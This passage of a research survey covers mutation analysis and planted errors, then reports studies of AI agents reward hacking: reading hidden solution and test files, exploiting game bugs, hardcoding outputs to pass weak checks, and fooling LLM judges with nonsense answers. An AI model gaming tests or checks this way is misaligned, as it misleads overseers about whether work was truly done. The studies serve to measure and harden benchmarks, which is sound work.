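Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) used ordinary mutants to assess fuzzers in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*. Running a separate fuzzing campaign on every mutant would take far too much computing time, so they pooled many mutants into one program and fuzzed them together. One fuzzer still needed about four years of processor time for 141,278 mutants across seven programs. The fuzzers detected only a small share of the mutants, partly because the planted faults were hard to trigger and partly because fuzzers usually detect only crashes, so they miss mutants that return a wrong answer without crashing.

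That second obstacle explains some of the gap between fuzzers and test suites, because a test suite contains the expected answers. The reference φ serves the same purpose in the robot experiment, so a subtle violation counts as much as an obvious one.

### Mutants written by language models

A language model can write mutants that imitate faults fixed operators can't, such as changing several lines at once, omitting a special case or calling a neighbouring function by mistake. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Using Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, had four models write mutants for Java programs with 440 real bugs. They judged these mutants more varied than those of earlier methods and closer to real bugs in behaviour.

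The most informative part of the experiment used newly collected bugs. Well-known collections such as the 357 Java faults have been public for years, so a model's training data may have included both the bugs and their repairs, and a "realistic" mutant may be a memorized real bug. On the new bugs, fault detection was 87% with the models' mutants and 69% with earlier methods. A later version of the study, with more models and more bugs, also found that the models' mutants were more likely than those from earlier methods to fail to compile, duplicate one another or be equivalent to the original program.

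Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2025) describe a more targeted use in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*. An engineer describes a worry in plain language, such as private data leaking into a log. A model plants faults of that kind, then writes tests that detect them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed. This rate measures whether the tests were useful, not whether the planted leaks resembled leaks that had happened.

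This approach could suit specifications, since an author's worries are often easier to write down than a list of formula edits. For example, the worry that someone could satisfy a specification without delivering anything covers a whole family of faulty specifications. Two precautions follow from the program studies. The experimenter still has to check that each edited specification has a reachable loophole. And if a model is also doing the search, a different model should plant the errors. Otherwise the planted errors will be ones the searching model readily generates, and the measured detection rate will be too high.

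### From programs to specifications

The idea of coupling carries over to specifications almost unchanged. In the warehouse example, nobody planted the loophole that lets the robot touch the charger for a single step and leave with a nearly empty battery. The author could repair the specification by adding a label f for "the battery is full" and requiring G(b → F f) instead of G(b → F c). The repaired text would then become the reference.

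Deleting the battery rule from the specification admits two bad runs, one that touches the charger briefly and one that ignores it. Dropping the G admits the same two. A search that finds only the run that ignores the charger scores 100% on these two mutants and still misses the real loophole. Finding the brief touch as well wouldn't raise its score, so in Just and colleagues' sense the real error is not coupled to either mutant. If the experimenter adds a third mutant by replacing f with c, only the brief touch exposes it, and the real error is coupled to that mutant. Whether the score can reflect this error therefore depends on the mutation operators. An operator that swaps one label for a weaker, related one is easy to leave out, because it requires knowing which labels are related. For the same reason, Just and colleagues doubted that mutation tools could imitate calls to a wrong but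 similar function.

A short specification yields few mutants, so there may be none that behave like a given real error. If only 1% did, a set of 40 would contain none about two times in three. But the 1% figure comes from programs with tens of thousands of lines, where most mutants are far from the fault. In a specification with three clauses, about a third of the mutants alter the clause that contains the error, so the share that behave like the error should be higher. Nobody appears to have measured that share.

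Omissions are harder to transfer. Gopinath and colleagues cite an earlier study of several hundred faults in nine C projects, in which 64% were missing code, 33% wrong code and under 3% extra code. In their own count, additions and removals were about equally common in repairs, though they counted changed passages, not whole faults. People's errors in LTL also tend to be omissions. Mutating a repaired program reproduces omissions well, because an operator can delete the code that the repair added. Papadakis and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made little difference whether the mutants came from the repaired program or the faulty one.

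A specification's reference usually hasn't had this kind of repair. If its author never thought to require that the parcel arrive undamaged, no deletion can plant that omission, because the clause was never there. Users of the seven-thousand-line program can report what is missing in a bug tracker, but a specification gets that kind of correction only if someone watches the trained robot and objects.

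Two more of the faults that no mutant reproduces have counterparts in specifications. The first is code that should not be there, which in a specification could be an unwanted exception. For example, "charge when the battery is low, unless carrying a parcel" lets the robot's battery run out on every delivery. Exceptions are a natural way to create a loophole, but operators that delete or swap parts of a formula don't add them. The second is the wrong algorithm. Its nearest counterpart is a wrong labelling function, such as one that marks the parcel as delivered whenever it touches the floor of the bay. No edit to the formula reproduces this error, so an experimenter has to plant errors in the labels too.

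The Java method could show whether planted specification errors are coupled to real ones. It needs pairs of specifications, one with an error that an author really made and one with the correction, and automated searches that do and don't find the resulting loophole. A limited search found no large public archive of such pairs, but there are small collections. Goldweber and colleagues confirmed ten errors in six verified systems, Ji and Xu confirmed a few dozen omissions in the specifications of two programs, and the LTL surveys contain many wrong formulas for short English sentences. These collections can't simply be pooled, because they use different notations and concern different kinds of system.

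A small collection of errors gives an imprecise estimate of the coupling rate. With 357 faults, a coupling rate of 73% has a 95% Wilson interval of about 69% to 78%. If seven of only ten specification errors were coupled, the interval would run from 40% to 89%, so planted errors could be a good guide or a poor one. A few hundred corrected errors in one notation would be enough to settle the question. Building that collection would take labour similar to Magma's: finding each correction in a project's history, separating it from unrelated edits, and restoring the error to a current version of the specification in an environment where somebody can check that the loophole is still reachable.

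## Planted loopholes searched by AI agents

Planting loopholes takes less labour than collecting real specification errors, and several groups have planted them for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line. Researchers call the exploitation of a loophole *reward hacking*, and the share of runs in which it happens the *hack rate*. A hack rate differs from a detection rate because a model can find a loophole without using it.

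### Twenty-one games with planted loopholes

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. They kept each game's reward for winning and added a software layer between the game and the model. This layer gives the model a small mock file system to explore and automatically records when the model uses a planted loophole. Earlier studies had people or other language models read through what an agent had done, which is slow or unreliable.

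There are four kinds of loophole, and many games have two of them. The hack rates are averages over 12 models.

| Loophole | Games | What counts as a hack | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden file contains the solution | 13 | Reading the file | 12.7% |
| The game's code has a bug, and the model can read the code | 5 | Exploiting the bug | 34.8% |
| A file reveals the opponent's instructions | 8 | Reading the file | 17.5% |
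| A file feeds text to the opponent on every turn | 8 | Writing to the file | 3.8% |

In the altered Wordle, for example, the game completes a short guess with letters from the secret word, so a player who guesses a single letter learns the other four. The altered Tower of Hanoi lets players put a large disc on a smaller one.

The experimenter plants the error in the environment here, rather than in the specification as in the warehouse example. The specification is still "win the game" and the intent is still "win it by playing", but the model can now satisfy the specification without satisfying the intent. The method also has no equivalent of the reference φ, because the software detects only the planted loopholes. Roth and colleagues therefore have to assume that the original game has no bugs.

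A recorded hack isn't always a clear violation. The instructions for Wordle, for example, give the model access to the file system and don't forbid reading any file. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. They think most hacks were deliberate, because models often described their actions as cheating and almost always repeated a hack after using it once.

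Each model played each game in five runs of three games, keeping its memory between games within a run. A run counted as a hack if the model used a loophole in any of the three games. The overall hack rate was 17.2%, with each kind of loophole given equal weight. Rates varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 Fast read the hidden solution in 56.3% of its runs, and three models never did. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of its runs, and five models never did. OpenAI's o3 often used the hidden solutions and the bugs but never accessed the opponent's files.

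The figures for single models are also imprecise because each model had only 25 runs with a planted bug. GPT-5.4 exploited the bug in 28% of those runs, with a Wilson interval of 14% to 48%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 25 runs cover only five games.

Roth and colleagues also ran experiments on what changes the hack rate, using five of the models:

- **Difficulty.** They made three puzzles harder, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose with difficulty.
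- **Prohibition.** Telling models to follow the rules lowered the hack rate, and explicitly forbidding hacks lowered it further, but it didn't reach zero.
- **Pressure.** Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under more pressure, and Roth and colleagues have no explanation for this.
- **Experience.** Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a solution hidden in the file system. They often played several games before they first found and used it. The other two models never used it in this setting.

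The last result means that a hack rate depends on the number of games per run, just as a detection rate depends on the search budget. An experimenter who stopped after one game would have missed many of the hacks.

### The same method on terminal tasks

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni applied the method to 89 programming and system-administration tasks from a widely used benchmark in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (August 2026). They added an "admin" folder to each task, containing the reference solution and the tests that grade the agent's work, as if left there by mistake. File watchers recorded every attempt to read or change these files.

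They ran five models on all 89 tasks with five versions of the instructions, each revealing more about the loophole than the last. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the model opened the solution or the tests.

| Model | No warning | "There may be a vulnerability" | "There may be an information leak" | "Don't access solutions or tests" | "Don't read the admin folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
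| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

(The column headings shorten the warnings, which also asked the model to avoid the first two problems.)

Agents hacked in 359 of the 2,183 completed runs (16.4%). This overall rate depends heavily on which warnings were tested, since agents hacked in 36% of runs without a warning but only a few per cent of runs with the most explicit ones. Agents also hacked more on harder tasks. In half of the runs with a hack, the first one came in the first quarter of the run.

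Roth and colleagues call these rates a lower bound on reward hacking, because an agent could have passed a task in another unintended way without opening the folder. The count may also include behaviour that a user would accept. According to the paper, a note in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the published text of the note only explains what the files are for. The software counted a hack in one run without a warning in which Claude Opus 5 read the tests, mentioned this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

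### Why a hack rate is not a detection rate

A model can use a loophole deliberately only if it has found it. The hack rate is therefore roughly the product of two shares:

hack rate = (share of loopholes found) × (share of those found that the model uses).

Suppose one model finds 90% of the planted loopholes and uses 10% of those, while another finds 30% and uses 60% of those. Their hack rates are 9% and 18%. Someone who used these rates to choose a model for finding loopholes would pick the second, though it finds only a third as many.

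Apart from accidental hacks, the hack rate is a lower limit on the share of loopholes found, but it can be far below the true share. GPT-5.6 Sol's hack rate went from 34.5% to 0% on the same 89 tasks with the same files in the same folder, though its ability to find the files can't have changed much. The 0% also doesn't show that the model found the files and left them alone, since it may not have looked for them.

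Sometimes a transcript shows the difference directly. In one game of Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out that the game was completing short guesses with the secret word, then decided not to use this because it broke the rules. The model had detected the planted bug, but the hack rate counts only its use. (The same transcript continues with the model investigating where the game stores the secret word.)

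The warnings may have affected both shares. A warning discourages a model from using a loophole but also alerts it that one may exist. This could explain why Gemini hacked more often when told of a possible vulnerability than when given no warning, though with fewer than 90 runs in each setting, the difference could be due to chance.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues came closest to separating whether a model finds a loophole from whether it is willing to use it, in an experiment with six hiding places for the Wordle solution. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the file's location. At the next, the file was in the model's home folder, where a single command to list the contents would reveal it. At the hardest, it was encrypted and buried among decoys, with the key in another folder. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in all 30 runs at the easiest level and in none at any of the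 others. They were evidently willing to read the solution when they knew where it was, but they didn't find it even in their home folder.

A model that is told where the solution is may treat that as permission to read it, which also complicates this experiment. The model might then read the file at the easiest level but leave it unread at the next, even if it found the file there.

No general "hacking ability" lets an experimenter calculate one share from the other. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran four of their models on two existing benchmarks. In one, the tests contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by violating the instructions. The four models did this on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On the other benchmark, they hacked at most 2% of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the terminal tasks but least often on the tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions.

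### Asking a model to search

An experimenter can address the problem of willingness by making the search for loopholes the task. Two large audits have used this approach, but on existing benchmarks with no planted loopholes.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 terminal tasks from five benchmarks. Three frontier models were explicitly told to find ways to pass without doing the task, and had no access to the code that checks the result. A language model judged their attempts, with some human checking. The models found working exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the benchmark used for the "admin" folder experiment, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks, or 53%.

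*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were exploitable. It also describes a way to repair them, in which one agent looks for exploits and another changes the checks to block them, until the first agent finds no more or runs out of attempts. Many tasks had more than one exploit, so blocking the first exploit didn't make them safe. Even when the agent finds no more exploits, some loopholes may remain.

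These results are probably not independent. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) notes that the exploits from the hacker-fixer work are available in the Terminal Wrench dataset, whose title gives the total as 3,632. The other audit reports the same number. If the two audits share their data, the difference between 323 and 409 exploitable tasks may come partly from different criteria for what counts as an exploit.

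Neither audit gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the remaining tasks also have loopholes. Comparing the 53% with the hack rates on planted loopholes would also be misleading, because the audit behind the 53% tested whether any of three models could find any exploit in a task, while the hack rates show how often one model used a particular exploit without being asked to.

A limited search found no study in which researchers ask models to look for planted loopholes and then count the ones the models miss. Such a study would be a small extension of existing work. An experimenter could take the games with the six hiding places, ask each model to report every way of winning without playing properly, and check its reports against the list of planted loopholes. This would give a detection rate for each hiding place. The experimenter could also run the same models without the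 request to see how much of a low hack rate comes from restraint rather than from failure to find the loopholes. The "admin" folder would be less useful, since any model that lists the files in the working folder will see it.

### Learners rewarded for using the loophole

Training gives a model another reason to use a loophole, and the effect can be strong enough to override instructions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested four models with instructions that explained three loopholes, so the models didn't have to search for them. The instructions ranged from requesting the loopholes' use to forbidding it. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it. As the warehouse example showed, a learner may still miss a loophole, for instance because using it earns less than the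 intended behaviour.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied planted reward errors with much simpler agents in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four environments with deliberately wrong rewards and varied the agents' capabilities, for example by changing network size or training length. More capable agents often earned more of the wrong reward and less of the right one. In some cases this happened suddenly once capability passed a threshold. In a traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys but the reward was based on average speed. Larger networks learned to hold back cars waiting to join the motorway, which kept the traffic on it moving fast. A larger learner may therefore find a planted loophole that a smaller one misses, in which case a detection rate measured with the smaller one would be too low.

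More recent work with language models asks when hacking appears during training and which loophole comes first.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 1,000 programming problems. A program received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the full set of hidden tests or a much weaker check, so exploiting the weaker check earned the same reward as solving the problem. In the terms used for the warehouse robot, the reference φ is "passes the hidden tests", and the mutant φ′ adds "or passes the weaker check".

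The weaker check had two versions. In one, the instructions mentioned a function that would test the program but didn't show it, so the model could write its own version of the function, and the check ran that. The other used only the examples printed with the problem. One program for a grid-colouring problem returned 3, 6 and 580,986 for particular grid sizes and 0 for all others.

Deng and colleagues define a hack slightly differently from a loophole as defined by φ and φ′. A program that solves the problem correctly, and so satisfies φ, counts as a hack if the model also wrote a test function that accepts wrong answers. With the printed examples, a program counts as a hack only if it passes all of them and fails every other test. A program that passes the examples and a few of the other tests earns the full reward and violates φ, but doesn't count. Calculating a detection rate from these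 data would require reclassifying the programs first.

Deng and colleagues define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the programs are hacks. They collected 325 training runs with 33 different settings and found that the initial hack rate doesn't determine the onset. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the onset than models that hacked less. The other settings mattered a great deal:

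- Generating more programs per problem at each step could bring the onset forward, probably because a rare hack then has more chances to appear and earn reward.
- Training on easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for the end, when few correct programs are left to compete with the hacks.
- Runs with identical settings reached the onset at different steps.

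They also built a simulator to predict the onset without running the training. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities that the model will write a correct program, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of programs from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for those problems and others according to what earned reward, using effects learned from real runs. After learning from ten runs of the small model, it predicted the median onset for the larger model under eight settings with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of the larger model to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5%. One of the eight settings has zero error by both methods, perhaps because no run reached the onset and the method then assigns the last training step. Without that setting, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

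Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orders of training problems that should delay hacking. In real training, hacking began on average 96.6% later with these orders than with four ordinary ones. If training had stopped at a fixed step, the same learner might therefore have exposed the same loophole under one order and appeared to find nothing under another.

### Which loophole a learner exploits first

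Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied loopholes that already existed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and used another language model to judge its answers. These judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a single opening brace, a phrase like "Thought process:" with nothing after it, or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 such patterns.

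Their prediction is that the learner will first exploit the pattern with the highest *exposure*. With N answers per training step, exposure is

N × (chance that the learner produces the pattern) × (chance that the judge accepts it).

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded uses per step. With 256 answers, a pattern that the learner produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6.

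Only 19 of the untrained learner's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 pattern families. Even if the judge accepted all 19, the total exposure would be below 0.03, or about eight rewarded uses in 300 training steps. In the runs where the learner came to exploit a pattern, it had first collected between 234 and 804 rewarded uses.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in the learner before the main training. They replaced some of the correct answers it was learning from with the patterns, at rates chosen independently of what the judges accepted. Against the judge that was easiest to fool, three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, while the learner exploited the judge in all three matching runs with planted patterns. Because the loopholes were the same in both cases, the runs without planting show that a rewarded search can miss loopholes known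 to exist.

The learner came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the learner produced most often in only 2. In six more runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler predictions, and exposure gave the correct prediction in all six. The evidence comes from a single small model, and in the main runs the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the answers used in preliminary training, so the results give little indication of how often such habits arise naturally.

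All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem and reinforces it according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. If only one of the eight answers earns a reward, that reward is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 0.7 if five do. On a hard problem, a nonsense answer that the judge accepts may be the only one that earns anything, so training reinforces it strongly.

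This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding that the initial hack rate doesn't determine the onset, because the two studies make different comparisons. Lyu and colleagues compare patterns that compete within one run, under the same training settings. Deng and colleagues compare runs with different models and settings. A loophole's initial frequency can therefore help predict which loophole wins, even if it is a poor guide to when hacking takes over.

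One learner also exposes few loopholes per run, because it stops producing most other patterns once one takes over. Each run yielded only one or two exploited patterns. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two runs, the learner switched to another after only 10 or 20 steps. To measure how many planted loopholes such a learner can find, an experimenter would have to block each one after its discovery and train again, as the hacker-fixer loop does with benchmark tasks. Planting each loophole in its own copy of the specification avoids this but requires a training run per copy.

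### AI reviewers on inserted and natural bugs

A model that reviews a program is asked to report errors, so its score doesn't depend on its willingness to exploit them. Several studies have also compared inserted bugs with naturally occurring ones, a comparison still missing for loophole searches. Fuzzers found the inserted bugs much more easily. For AI reviewers, which kind is easier to find depends on how the inserted bugs were made.

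OpenAI ran an early version of this comparison, training a model based on GPT-4 to review code produced by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and to check that a reviewing model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs came from answers that a person had already rated badly because of a clear problem.

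The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot than the natural ones, and more severe on average, which is the reverse of the result with fuzzers. This is partly because the programmers had selected the inserted bugs for being hard to find, and partly because the natural ones were by definition bugs that somebody had found. McAleese and colleagues warn that the two kinds are quite different and suggest that a model trained to insert realistic bugs might do better.

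*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) made a more tightly controlled comparison, using 42 hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each design had a correct version, a faulty version that a language model had written while trying to implement it, and a mutant with one changed operator. Simulation confirmed that both faulty versions failed. Twelve AI models then judged each version separately against the specification, without running it. They missed the mutant in 9 of 504 judgments (1.8%) and the real bug in 28 of 504 (5.6%). Mahmud suggests that mutants were easier to catch because the error is a single visible symbol, while a real bug is in code that a model generated to look right.

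The difference is statistically significant if all 504 judgements count as independent. The judgements cover only 42 designs, though, so a few difficult designs could account for many of the misses. Ten of the 12 models did worse on the real bugs, which is some reassurance that the difference is real.

A gap of this size would hardly affect Mills's estimate of the total number of errors, but it would badly distort the estimate of how many remain. If a program has 100 real bugs and the reviewers find 94, dividing 94 by the 98.2% detection rate on mutants gives an estimated total of about 96. That total is only 4% too low, but it implies that 2 bugs remain undetected when there are really 6.

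Mahmud inspected the faulty designs that reviewers had accepted, a check that would also be useful in a loophole audit. In six of the original 120 pairs, the "faulty" design did the same thing as the correct one and had failed only because of quirks of the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, these six accounted for half of all the missed bugs. They were in effect equivalent mutants that a test had wrongly confirmed as errors.

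The study also counted false alarms and examined the reasons the models gave. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs in the main set of 114 designs, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs. Together, the 12 models named the actual defect in 94% of their correct detections, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs and correctly explained only 41%. A language model that searches specifications for loopholes could also raise its score by declaring every one faulty. Requiring it to produce a trace that satisfies φ′ and violates φ would prevent this.

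In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) report a much larger gap. They gave five models 100 code changes with bugs inserted by rule and 50 real bug fixes from well-known open-source projects. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that are correct, was 0.847 on the inserted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

Most of this gap probably comes from the length of the changes and the way bugs were marked, rather than from whether the bugs were real. The typical inserted bug came in a change of 5 lines, and the typical real one in a change of 117 lines. Kumar and colleagues found that scores fell steeply as changes got longer. They also marked the real bugs automatically, treating every passage that a fix altered as the location of a bug, although fixes often include unrelated tidying. On a separate benchmark of 50 real changes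 with comments chosen by people, the same model scored 0.364. One member of the team works for a company whose reviewing product supplied the test instructions, which is a reason for caution but doesn't obviously favour either kind of bug.

All three comparisons use natural bugs that a human rater, a simulator or the developers who fixed them had already caught. An auditor cares most about the bugs that everybody missed, and McAleese and colleagues have some evidence on these. They ran their reviewing model on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. Where the model reported a problem, people looked at the answer again with the model's review, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a review, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. So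 the model found real errors that the first rater had overlooked, but the experiment can't show how many it missed, because nobody had planted known errors in those answers.
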